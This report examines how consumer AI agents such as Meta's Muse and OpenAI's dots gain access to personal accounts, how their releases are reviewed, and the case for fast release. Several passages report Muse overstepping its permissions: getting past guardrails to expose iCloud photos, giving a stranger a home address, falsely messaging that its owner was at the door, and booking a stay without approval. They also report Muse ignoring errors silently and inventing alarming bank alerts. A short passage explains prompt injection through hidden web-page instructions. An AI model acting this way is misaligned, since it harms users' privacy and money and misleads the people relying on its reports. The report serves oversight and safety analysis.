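# Fast release and safety review in consumer AI agent products

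## How AI agents get access and who approves their release

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that repeatedly decides on an action and carries it out, such as sending mail or buying something. In September 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released an agent called Muse to the general public, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released agents it calls dots. Both products can work with a person's accounts, messages and files, and can act on what they find there without waiting for a new request.

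Large AI developers have also made safety commitments, which are public promises to test, limit or withhold a model or product under stated conditions. Much of the danger from consumer agents is mundane. An agent may have access to far more of someone's personal accounts and information than its job requires, and companies add users and features within weeks of launch. Whether anyone inside the company notices a problem in time depends partly on how the agent got its access and partly on who has to approve the release.

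### From chatbot to agent

Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, explains that agents run on the same kind of model as chatbots but work in a loop, so they can keep taking steps while the user is looking elsewhere instead of stopping after one answer. Software around the model gives it a goal and a list of tools, such as "search mail" or "create calendar event". The model requests a tool, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model picks its next step. This repeats until the model judges the job finished or needs to ask the user something.

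The software around the model, not the model itself, opens a mailbox, using whatever keys and permissions that software holds. An agent's access scope is everything it can read or change, regardless of what anyone intended, and instructions to the model do not alter that scope. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* recommends telling a dot never to send a message without approval of the exact wording. This sensible rule makes an unwanted message less likely, but it does not remove the dot's ability to send mail.

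Each Muse agent runs on its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Dots are set up similarly. In *OpenAI’s Dots*, Voorhees (2026) found that a new dot had access only to a virtual Linux computer and asked for more tools as his tasks required them. Separate machines help keep users' agents away from each other, but they don't limit what an agent can reach once its owner connects it to other tools.

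### Four routes to a person's data

A connected account is the neatest way to give an agent access. The user picks a service, such as Google, which shows its own sign-in page listing the permissions the agent's maker wants. If the user agrees, Google issues a token, a long string of characters that the agent's software sends with each request, so the agent's maker never needs the password. The service can limit the token to particular permissions, such as reading mail but not sending it, and enforces that limit itself. It can also let the token expire or cancel it when the user disconnects.

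OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists possible connections including Google, Microsoft and iCloud mail and calendars, Google Drive, and a directory of more than 10,000 plugins. Meta told Axios that Muse's users can grant read and write access separately, and can limit a permission to one task, transaction or period of time. Tom's Guide warns that a dot can use connections the user has already made to ChatGPT. This makes old connections risky, because a person who connected a drive last year for one spreadsheet may have forgotten what else is in it.

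Operating-system permissions are less precise. A phone keeps apps out of one another's data unless the owner agrees, but that permission often covers a channel that many apps share. For example, an app with Android's notification access can read the text of incoming messages that other apps show in notifications. According to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a Reuters report, testers got Muse to read messages from the encrypted service Signal in this way, without using Meta's own tool for connecting apps. The same request failed on an iPhone. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* points out that the agent read messages that were already legible on the owner's device, so Signal's encryption was not broken.

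Screen control gives an agent even more access. Apple's accessibility tools, which exist to help people with disabilities operate a Mac, let a program read the screen and press buttons. Combined with screenshots, they give an agent roughly the access of a person at the keyboard, without any service having to issue a token. In the same tests, Muse read Signal messages on a Mac this way. On 16 November Apple separated accessibility access from broader control of the device in a test version of macOS, though IBTimes UK reports that permissions people had already granted stay in force. A dot cannot use its owner's computer until the owner allows it. Voorhees found that it can then use one Mac at a time, provided the ChatGPT app is open there.

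The last route is a stored password or login. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) describes the steps, based on OpenAI's help pages. The dot asks to sign in to a site, and the user checks the address and approves a login saved in a password manager. That approval also covers later visits, because the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the site's cookies. OpenAI says a password from the manager 1Password is never exposed to the model, but this protection does not cover passwords pasted into the chat.

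Hiding the password keeps it secret but does not limit what an agent can do in the account. A signed-in browser can normally do whatever the account holder can do on that site, so OpenAI has to set the limits. The company requires the user to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money, and says that a dot will ask before making a payment or booking. An outside service can refuse a forbidden request made with a token, but when an agent uses a login, the user relies mostly on the agent's maker to prevent such requests.

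Both companies add a further check before an agent uses its access. Muse can only suggest an action, and a separate system called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts. Bonifacic (2026), in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, reported that a dot's background research is read-only. However, Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small step start approving by reflex, and OpenAI has since made dots less likely to ask for permission that the user has already given.

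Checks on an agent's actions can stop a purchase, but they do less to protect information the agent has already read. Ebrahim Bagheri, an information scientist at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that users can withdraw access later but there is "no taking back" what the agent has seen.

### Mistakes, overreach and their look-alikes

Suppose Ana asks an agent to find a free evening for dinner with friends. The task needs only her calendar, but the setup screen also turned on access to her email, and she tapped through it, so the agent can now read ten years of messages from her doctor. This is an access-scope mistake, meaning that people have given an agent more access than its task needs or than the user understands. It has not caused any harm yet and may never do so.

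Now suppose that Ana did mean to let the agent change her calendar, so that it could enter the dinner. It finds no free evening, so it cancels her physiotherapy appointment to make one. Her permission was reasonable, but the cancellation was overreach, which means using existing access for something the user did not authorise.

An outside attacker might hide instructions in a restaurant's web page for visiting agents to forward their owners' mail to a stranger, and Ana's agent might comply. Security specialists call this prompt injection. OpenAI acknowledges in its help pages, which Xcelcor quotes, that its defences reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. The damage depends heavily on what the agent can access, since an agent that can see only a calendar can't forward mail.

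A hallucination, meaning information that a model has invented, can look like the worst failure, a leak of another customer's data. Ana's agent tells her that "your balance at Northfield Bank is $3,120", but she has no account there. Perhaps the agent has shown her another customer's data, or perhaps neither the account nor the sum exists. The message would be the same either way, and only the company's records of what the agent retrieved could settle the question. Meta's employees reported messages of this kind from Muse. The company called many of them hallucinations, but Reuters, in The Straits Times, could not establish whether that was right.

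The distinctions matter because reviewers have to look for each failure in a different way. They can find an access-scope mistake before launch by listing every permission and asking what it is for. Overreach shows up only in the agent's behaviour, so someone has to run the agent through many tasks and watch what it does.

Real cases can be harder to classify than Ana's. Meta and Google both responded to the Signal findings by saying that users explicitly or deliberately grant the permissions in question. That may be true, and it is relevant to whether Muse overreached, but it does not rule out the access-scope mistake, which depends on what the user understood when tapping "allow".

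### From prototype to public release

A new agent usually begins as a prototype that a small team runs on test accounts. Employees then try it on their own phones and mailboxes, which contain real, untidy data. Next, the company releases it to customers, often through a staged rollout that starts with a small share of users and expands only if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a formal version of this process for its models, with research, internal deployment and external deployment stages, and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

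OpenAI released Dots in stages. They launched on 29 September, and Pro subscribers got them before the much larger group of Plus subscribers, who got access on 2 December. That day OpenAI also extended Dots to the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, and switched them on by default for Enterprise customers. In the same announcement, it introduced sign-in with saved logins and payment through a new ChatGPT Wallet. This increased both the number of users and what each agent could do on the same day. Staging works best when a company changes one of these at a time, because the early group's good experience is little evidence about a power that group did not have.

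Several kinds of staff work on an agent's access and release, and their titles vary by company. Product managers decide what the agent is for, which connections the set-up screen offers and when the product should ship. They usually also choose the default settings, which apply unless the user changes them. Safety staff assess whether the model or product may cause harm, for instance by testing whether it acts without approval. Security staff protect systems and data. They check how the company stores tokens and whether an intruder could take over an agent. Privacy staff review the use of personal data, including how long the company keeps it.

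Security, privacy and safety staff can each review an agent correctly and still miss an excessive permission. For example, an assistant for restaurant bookings might request access to notifications. Security staff may find that it handles the data safely, privacy staff may find that the consent screen mentions the data, and safety staff may find that the model behaves well in tests, without anyone asking why the assistant needs notifications at all.

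If one of them objects, the effect depends on whether they advise, sign off or hold a veto. An adviser gives an opinion, but the product's managers may go ahead anyway. Sign-off is stronger because the process requires a named person's approval, though a senior executive can often overrule a refusal. A person or body with a veto can stop a release even if the product's managers want to go ahead. A release gate is a point that a product cannot pass until it has met a named test or a named person has approved it. Any of these people may take part in the review at a gate, but an adviser's objection does not stop the product from passing.

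Under OpenAI's 2023 plan, a specialist team reports on a model's risks, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the report, the company's leadership decides, and the board of directors can veto the decision, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). After the 2025 revision, the advisory group still makes recommendations and management has the final say, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes. The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power than the advisory group because it can delay a release until the model meets safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. In its November 2026 account, OpenAI is less definite about how often these bodies step in, saying that the advisory group "may" review the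 company's determinations and the committee may oversee them.

OpenAI has held back at least one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* links the delay to the model's ability to stay within scope and authorisation. This kind of check helps protect dot users from an agent that oversteps its permissions, but it might not catch a set-up screen that gives a well-behaved model too much access.

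### What the safety commitments cover

OpenAI's main commitment is its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) names three tracked areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any area could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold could open new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI not to deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and to apply safeguards during development once a model is Critical. In September 2026, OpenAI announced the first Critical rating in *Path to Astra*, for Astra's ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws. Dots, which run on Astra, went on sale four weeks later.

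The framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. An access-scope mistake is plausible, a reviewer can measure it by counting permissions, and Bagheri's point about data already seen suggests that it can be irremediable. But one person's exposed mailbox is not severe in the framework's sense, and the risk is not "net new" because software has long asked for too many permissions.

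A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, responds to California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It covers offensive hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its definition of severe harm includes an incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion. A consumer agent could in principle meet that definition, since a fault that cost ten million users $100 each would reach $1 billion if one counts it as a single incident. The section on loss of control is the most relevant here because it mentions unauthorised action by a model and conduct that would be theft if a human did it. However, its tiers are based on how capable, autonomous and deceptive the model is, so connecting the same model to a million more mailboxes would not move it up a tier.

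This evidence covers only OpenAI. Anthropic, Google and Meta publish their own frameworks. Some overlap is likely because the Californian and European rules also apply beyond OpenAI, but OpenAI's wording does not show whether the other frameworks say more about permissions. OpenAI's framework may also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework.

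OpenAI does address authorisation elsewhere. It points to a system card, a published account of safety testing, which describes how it tests protections such as drafting an email and waiting for approval to send it. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reported that in October OpenAI added clearer guidance on authorisation and side effects to its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The company acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. The guidance covers the model's conduct and does not specify how much access the product should give it.

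## Meta's Muse agent from delayed launch to access complaints

Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Reuters reporter Katie Paul that the company held Muse back in April to make it more secure. Meta released the agent on 8 September 2026. Shah said the extra work had allowed it to "cross the threshold" and "hit the minimum bar" for release.

So a security concern did delay the launch, and the delay was long for an industry in which companies add features within weeks. The standard for release is less clear, because neither of Shah's phrases identifies a test that Muse had to pass or a person who could have refused to release it. He also said that nobody could rule out mistakes altogether.

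In June, Meta hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, three founders of the AI security start-up Virtue AI, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). The hires are consistent with Shah's account that Meta was working on the security of its agents, though the three may not have worked on Muse.

### Launch week

Meta first offered Muse only to people aged 18 and over in the United States, as SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* reported. The basic version is free, and heavier users pay $20 or $100 a month. That week, Meta employees were still testing the agent, known internally as Hatch, and posting about the results.

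Some employees liked Muse a great deal. One wrote that it had been so useful on a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia that it had become "the third participant". Others reported mundane reliability problems that did not expose anyone's data. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, kept getting logged out, sometimes several times in a few minutes. Another employee asked Muse to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly, but it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and ignored errors without reporting them.

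One post described a worse case, in which Muse, asked to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, got around its guardrails and exposed a person's iCloud photos. This looks like overreach, since the agent went past a limit to finish its task. It also points to a security flaw, because the guardrails failed to limit the agent's access. Meta did not respond when Paul asked about the specific posts, and her report does not establish whether the people who approved the launch knew about this one.

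She also reported that major technical and security incidents inside Meta had risen 40% in a year, and that the time staff spent dealing with them had risen 70%. The causes were a surge in coding with AI and problems with agents. Those figures cover the whole company, so they are weak evidence about Muse itself, but they suggest that the people who would have to fix Muse were already busy.

### The protections Meta built

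According to Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse* (2026), each user's virtual machine holds the agent, its browser, the user's data and the credentials for any connected service. Sentinel, which decides whether Muse's proposed actions can proceed, runs on the same machine, but Meta separates it from Muse at the system level. This presumably means an attacker who has misled Muse cannot simply tell it to turn Sentinel off.

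Muse cannot reach the internet without Sentinel's approval, according to SiliconANGLE. When Muse tries to send an email, for example, Sentinel checks for an existing permission that covers the action. The email can go out if there is one; otherwise, Sentinel can prompt the user. Meta told Axios that Muse needs approval for more sensitive actions, while lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised go ahead without a new request.

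Users can give Muse read-only access to services such as email, and can let it use a stored password without revealing the password to it. The payment service Link gives Muse a single-use card number. A log shows the user everything the agent has done and plans to do. Meta says it does not give its advertising systems users' conversations with Muse or the data on the virtual machine. It does train its models on people's interactions with Muse unless they opt out.

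Meta plans to offer a version later in 2026 that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds. The company says even Meta will then be unable to read the contents, which implies that it technically can now.

Most of these measures protect the machine in the cloud and control what leaves it. But Muse also has phone and Mac apps, and a permission on one of those devices can bring private information in. The launch post does not mention phone notifications. A user could choose each connected service carefully, grant read-only access, and still not realise that a separate phone permission covered apps missing from Muse's list of connections.

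### Complaints from outside Meta

Muse passed 2.5 million downloads in 13 days, according to data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower cited in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026). On the thirteenth day, 21 September, the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in the Mac app.

The app had an undocumented setting that determined where it sent dictated speech for transcription. Malware already running under the user's account could change this setting without special macOS permission and redirect the dictation to an attacker's server. The app also sent its authentication token, which let whoever held it control the agent. Wardle used a hijacked session to get the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona.

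The attack required a good deal of luck or preparation. TechRadar's *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* lists three conditions: the attacker had already compromised the Mac, the owner used voice dictation, and the owner had connected other apps to Muse. Under those conditions, the attacker could use Muse to search the Mac for valuable data instead of writing software to do it. Wardle's finding is an ordinary security flaw that involved no mistaken permission or misbehaviour by the model, but Muse's broad access made it much more dangerous. Meta removed the setting from the public version within a day. Columbus found that even after the fix, companies' security teams had no central view of what Muse could reach on their employees' machines.

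That month, Jason Aten, a columnist at the business magazine Inc., separately complained that Muse had synced 187,000 lines of messages from his Mac even though he had turned off Full Disk Access. This macOS permission lets an app read most of the files on a computer. The figure comes from Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió* (2026). According to Business Today's *Meta’s Muse AI raises privacy concerns after accessing Signal messages*, Aten had explicitly refused permission, and Meta called the incident a bug.

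By that account, the case is a security flaw rather than an access-scope mistake, because Aten seems to have understood the request and refused it, and the app read his messages anyway.

In the best-known case, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology online, let Muse handle a Facebook Marketplace listing for a computer keyboard in late September as an experiment. Sataua reports that Muse agreed a deal with a buyer and gave out Robb's home address. When the buyer turned up outside late at night, Muse sent him a message from Robb's account saying "Yep, I'm here!" Robb didn't know about any of this until afterwards. He and the buyer made amends, and Meta contacted him to discuss what had gone wrong.

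This is the clearest example of overreach in Muse's record. Robb had asked the agent to deal with buyers, which arguably covered most of this, since a buyer collecting a keyboard needs an address. But agreeing to let it negotiate did not mean agreeing to let it send a stranger to his house without telling him, and he never asked it to claim that he was at the door. It is unclear why the approval step did not prevent this. Sentinel may have treated the messages as part of a task Robb had already approved, or it may not have classed a home address as sensitive.

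### What Muse sent to Meta's staff

Reuters published its investigation on 18 November, and The Straits Times also ran it. It drew on more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions by Muse since its launch. Many came from a group where employees report problems to the team that builds the agent. Because people post there when something has gone wrong, the posts are good evidence of what kinds of failure occurred, but almost none of how common they were. By the time the investigation was published, Muse had more than 10 million downloads, and about a quarter of account holders were returning each day.

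Several employees lost money or nearly did. One reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. If the post is accurate, this was overreach, and it also got past the check Meta had promised before purchases. Another said the agent had mistakenly enrolled his dog in an insurance plan at $888 a month, up from the $200 he had been paying, according to UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*. That could also be overreach, or a mistake in a task he had assigned. Muse also hallucinated transactions that had never happened and prices for products that people did buy, and some of these hallucinations cost users money.

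The messages that worried staff most seemed to belong to other people. Muse wrote to employees about childcare requests they had not made, career advice they had not sought and orders they had not placed, often as if replying to a question. In one man's usual updates on weather and tides for fishing, Muse included the balances of a Capital One account and a Charles Schwab account, to the cent. He wrote that he had never shared a bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it, and that he feared he was seeing someone else's information.

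The cause of the bank messages is still unknown. A leak from another user would be a serious security flaw, because it would mean that the separation between virtual machines had failed somewhere. If the agent made the messages up, they alarmed the recipient but harmed no one else.

There is some evidence that Muse invented messages. In early November, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team told the feedback group that built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions, and that it appeared to hallucinate messages in response. Constantin (2026), in *'An extreme privacy violation'*, quotes him as saying that the inventions tend towards "the most uncomfortable topics", such as money and security. Muse had also sent people bitcoin balances that Meta says were fabricated. The explanation is believable, since a model told to write something when it has nothing to write about may well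 produce a plausible personal alert. However, it came from the team responsible for the product, and the team member said only that this appeared to be the cause.

Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't reflect well on the product, because it means that Meta's decision to have Muse start conversations between sessions caused the false alerts.

Muse offered to message a seller about collecting a coffee table, and the employee replied that this was "not my conversation". The agent then said it had brought in details of a delivery that did not seem to be his. This case, too, could be either a leak or a hallucination, because the model could have invented both the delivery and its explanation.

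### How Muse read Signal messages

The Signal case began when an employee wrote, in one of the same posts, that Muse had reminded her on her personal phone to answer her sister's Signal message. She said she had definitely not given it access to other apps and did not recall being asked. A colleague, who was also surprised by chats about apps he had not connected, said he had found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones.

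Reuters described her post to staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, and worked with them on the tests in which Muse read Signal messages on an Android phone and a Mac but not on an iPhone. Muse used permissions granted during its initial set-up.

Signal encrypts a message on the sender's phone, and only the recipient's device can decrypt it. After decrypting the message, the Signal app normally passes the sender's name and the text to Android, which shows them in a notification. Muse's notification access let it read the decrypted text there. Signal users can prevent this by setting the app to leave message text out of notifications.

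Signal also decrypts a conversation before displaying it on a Mac's screen, so controlling the screen was enough for Muse to read it.

The iPhone result probably has more to do with Apple's operating system than with special care in Muse's design. Apple does not ordinarily let one iPhone app read another's notifications or operate its screen, so Muse had no equivalent permission to request during set-up. The same agent had quite different access on the two phones, and few people would have guessed this from using it.

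The Signal episode was a mistake in the scope of Muse's access, and a reviewer could have spotted it on a list of the agent's permissions. An assistant has sensible uses for notification access, but the employee did not understand that it covered Signal, and nothing suggests that she wanted Muse to read her sister's messages. The case for calling the episode overreach is weaker, because Muse used the permission roughly as Android defines it and Meta designed the agent to offer unprompted reminders.

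The testers told Muse to read the messages, whereas the employee got a reminder she had not requested. The tests therefore showed that Muse could get the text, but not how often it does so unasked. Signal is also hardly a neutral tester, since it competes with Meta's WhatsApp. This matters less because AI Now took part and Meta, in its reply, defended the access instead of denying it.

### How the companies replied

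Daniel Roberts, a spokesperson for Meta, called the examples in the investigation "isolated incidents". He said that the company prioritises safety, tests extensively internally and continuously updates its products, and that Muse has to see and interact with people's computers to work for them. He also argued that users explicitly grant Muse its permissions, and said Meta had already addressed the hallucinations behind many of the suspected account mix-ups. According to UA.News, Meta also told the technology site Ars Technica that its employees use versions of Muse that differ from the public one, and that it needs internal testing to find problems and strengthen privacy.

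The point about test versions is fair. Employees who try unfinished software are supposed to find faults, and some of those faults may never have reached a customer. But Robb, Aten and the Signal testers did not work for Meta, so their cases are better evidence about the public product than the employee posts.

Meta's other answers are harder to accept as they stand. The incidents may well be rare among millions of users, but neither Meta nor Reuters has published a rate. Meta itself described Aten's case as a bug, which makes it an exception to the claim about explicit permission. As for the hallucinations, a member of the Muse team described a similar complaint in late September as a temporary glitch that Meta resolved the same day, but the message with the bank balances came in November.

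Google's point that people deliberately grant notification access may be compatible with the employee's finding that it was on by default. Muse may request the access as a standard step during set-up, and a user may approve it along with everything else. Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does, which is a lot to expect of someone who does not know what it can read.

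Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, accused Meta of launching Muse without any respect for basic privacy or cybersecurity. She called it "technologically reckless" to release agents that can gain wide access to people's devices. She wants a consistent way for developers to mark an app as off-limits to agents. AI companies would have to honour the mark, and operating system makers would have to enforce it. This would protect Signal's users even if they had tapped "allow" without thinking, but it would also stop an agent from reading Signal for someone who wanted it to.

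Apple took the most concrete action. In October it promised more control over apps' access to data on the Mac, saying some developers had used Full Disk Access in ways that could put users at risk. Its November update sharply restricted how developers can use accessibility tools and added permissions designed for agents. Reuters judged that this effectively blocked the access Muse had used on the Mac. However, the update left existing permissions in force, according to IBTimes UK, so it may do little for people who had already set up Muse. Google said it was considering changes to give people more control over what they authorise, but announced none.

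Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has cited Muse's protections in dismissing calls for industry-wide safety standards.

### Regulators and the British launch

The first official action came within a week, on 23 November, when Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced that he was leading a multi-state investigation of Muse, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). He did not name the other states. His office sent Meta a civil investigative demand, which attorneys general use to formally request documents before deciding whether to sue, and gave the company 30 days to respond.

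The demand covers how Meta uses data from Muse's users, whether the agent creates a profile of "every person in the user's life", and how well the company keeps minors from using it. Knudsen is investigating whether Meta broke Montana's consumer protection laws by failing to keep the product safe and secure. So far he has cited press reports and has not announced any findings. If Meta's documents include records of what Muse retrieved, they could show where the bank balances came from.

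Meta launched Muse in Britain the next day, with partners including Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and easyJet. Two regulators had spoken to Meta beforehand, according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told Meta that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta agreed to a voluntary reporting scheme that will let the office scrutinise the technology.

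The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, got Meta to make its terms and conditions fairer before the launch. Sarah Cardell, the authority's chief executive, said it now needs to examine how Muse works in practice. Both regulators advised people to check which tasks an agent can do without their approval.

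## The case for releasing early and correcting quickly

Many of Muse's faults emerged only after people used it on their own phones and accounts. Many software engineers would expect this, and some think it is how a product becomes safe. They believe a company should release early, watch closely and fix what breaks. They argue that real use reveals faults that tests miss, that small, frequent changes are easier to fix than large ones, and that delay keeps the product from people it would help.

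Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, said bluntly in IBM's *GPT-5.6 launches, but OpenAI is taking it slow* that if developers put everything "out in the wild", everybody will discover the true problems and the developers can fix them. Hay was arguing for openness in AI models generally. OpenAI has developed the idea at more length and with more reservations.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually more capable systems and using the experience of each to make the next one safer. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it now expects AI to improve continuously, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If powerful AI instead arrived in one sudden jump, the company could only rehearse for that moment, and it would make sense to treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to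 warrant. OpenAI says it took that more cautious approach when it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. The company also argues that release gives society time to adapt and gets the benefits to people sooner.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 supports the case for learning through release. The company began giving outside developers access in June 2020 and later wrote that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. Testing before release is weak at catching unexpected misuse because people write tests for the faults they have thought of.

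OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent example. The company let some employees use a model built to work on one task for a very long time, and it behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. That seems right, but the users were OpenAI's own staff and the company was monitoring them, so the episode supports small-scale trials much more strongly than it supports releasing a model to millions of people.

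The claim about lost benefits is harder to check. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it said the model could cut an apartment search from six hours to under ten minutes, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. This is the company's own example, but if a product saved many people even a fraction of that time, a month's delay would lose them many hours in total.

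Caution can also make the product worse. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised task and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when it meets an obstacle. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back over its scope problems, was less lazy than earlier models. In November OpenAI acknowledged that its newer safety requirements slow its releases. So OpenAI, the best-known advocate of iterative deployment, does not follow Hay's version of it.

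### "Move fast and break things"

Facebook, now Meta, gave this attitude its best-known slogan. Mark Zuckerberg listed "Move Fast" among five core values in a 2012 letter to potential investors, as Snopes' *Did Mark Zuckerberg Say, ‘Move Fast And Break Things’?* recounts. He wrote that moving fast lets a company build more and learn faster, and that most companies slow down too much as they grow.

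Andrew Bosworth, the Meta executive whom Muse kept logging out, defended the motto in *Move Fast, Break Things Explained* as a warning against getting comfortable. His example was Facebook's bold decision to open its network for college students to everyone, which could have driven away the college users without attracting a larger audience. The risk he describes was mostly to Facebook's own business, whereas much of the risk of releasing an agent that reads mail falls on the people whose mail it reads.

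In 2014 Zuckerberg replaced the motto with "move fast with stable infra", short for infrastructure. Developers had complained that Facebook's updates broke the apps they built on it. Facebook promised them that it would fix all major bugs within 48 hours (The Next Web, 2014) and keep functions such as logging in with Facebook stable for at least two years (BuzzFeed News, *Facebook's "Move Fast, Break Things" Era Is Over*).

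Zuckerberg said Facebook made the change because breaking things "wasn't helping us to move faster", as the company had to slow down to fix the bugs (Hoffmann, 2014, *Reckoning with a Decade of Breaking Things*). Hoffmann, a critic of Facebook's attitude to the public, reads this as a commitment to efficiency. On that reading, Facebook corrected the problem once it saw the delays to its own work, and would have had less reason to notice harm to other people.

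### What surveys of software teams found

The best evidence for quick release comes from surveys of people who build and run software. Forsgren, Humble and Kim's *Accelerate* (2018) compares four ways of approving changes to live software. Some organisations require an outside body, such as a manager or a change approval board, to approve every change, and some require this only for high-risk changes. Others rely on review by colleagues or have no approval process.

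Organisations that sent every change to an outside body for approval took longer to release changes, released less often and took longer to restore service after a failure. The share of their changes that failed was no lower. The book concludes that this kind of outside approval is worse than having no approval process. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant link with performance.

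A year later, the *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) drew on six years of data from more than 31,000 professionals. In a passage quoted by the software company Redgate, it again found no evidence that a more formal process lowered the failure rate. It did find support for the idea that extra approvals lead to larger, less frequent and riskier releases.

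If a team releases one change and something breaks, it knows where to look and can reverse that change. If forty changes wait for a monthly meeting and go out together, the team has to work out which of them caused the problem, and reversing the release also removes the changes that worked.

*State Of Dev Ops Report*, a summary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, gives a failure rate below 15% for the teams that released many times a day, against 46–60% for the slowest teams. The fast teams recovered in minutes, while the slow ones took weeks. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

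These are associations in what people reported about their own workplaces. The surveys come from DORA, a research programme that has been part of Google Cloud since 2018. Its *Survey Questions* lists the items on approval, including the statement that an external body must approve production changes before implementation. An organisation with fragile systems may well create an approval board because it has had failures. If the board then brought a bad failure rate down to the average, the survey would show no correlation between approval and failures, and the board would look useless even though it had helped.

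The definition of failure matters even more for agents. DORA counts a deployment as failed if it needs immediate intervention, such as a reversal or an urgent fix. Muse's access to Android notifications worked as Meta had built it to, so it probably would not have counted as a failure. A team could score very well on this measure while its product read far more than its users realised.

DORA recommends review by colleagues and automated tests for ordinary changes, with extra scrutiny for high-risk ones. It lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, and it leaves approval boards a role in weighing time to market against business risk. The surveys are therefore a good argument against sending every code change to a committee, but they provide much less evidence about whether someone should approve an agent's access to private messages.

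### Faster coding with AI

Companies now write code with AI, so they can release more changes than the teams in the earlier surveys. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July. It scored each person on how much they relied on AI, trusted it and turned to it when a problem came up. People with higher scores reported that their teams delivered more changes, but also that delivery was less stable. The previous year's survey had linked AI with both lower output and greater instability, so teams had apparently learned to deliver more with AI without fixing the instability.

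DORA then tested the argument that instability is tolerable because fixes are quick. If this were true, instability should do less damage where people use more AI, but DORA found no such effect. Instability was still associated with worse product performance and more burnout, and DORA concluded that the argument "does not hold up". DORA warns that its survey compares people at a single point in time and cannot establish causes. Still, this is a direct test of the release-and-repair argument by a research programme whose earlier findings the argument's supporters often cite.

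Gene Kim, who co-wrote *Accelerate*, draws a different lesson in the foreword. He compares AI-assisted programming to driving at 50 miles an hour after a lifetime of walking at four, and argues that the controls have to speed up too. Spotify has tried to do this. After AI more than doubled its monthly merged code changes, it reviewed its quality controls and changed its testing, monitoring and ability to reverse releases, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

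DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) expects most organisations to go through a temporary dip in productivity and a period of instability when they adopt AI. According to InfoQ, its sample calculation assumes that the share of failed changes rises from 5% to 6%, which costs $344,000 in downtime. DORA treats this as a cost to budget for and does not think it justifies delaying adoption. That may be reasonable for a company whose website goes down, but the calculation covers the company's own costs, and an agent's worst faults may cost the company almost nothing.

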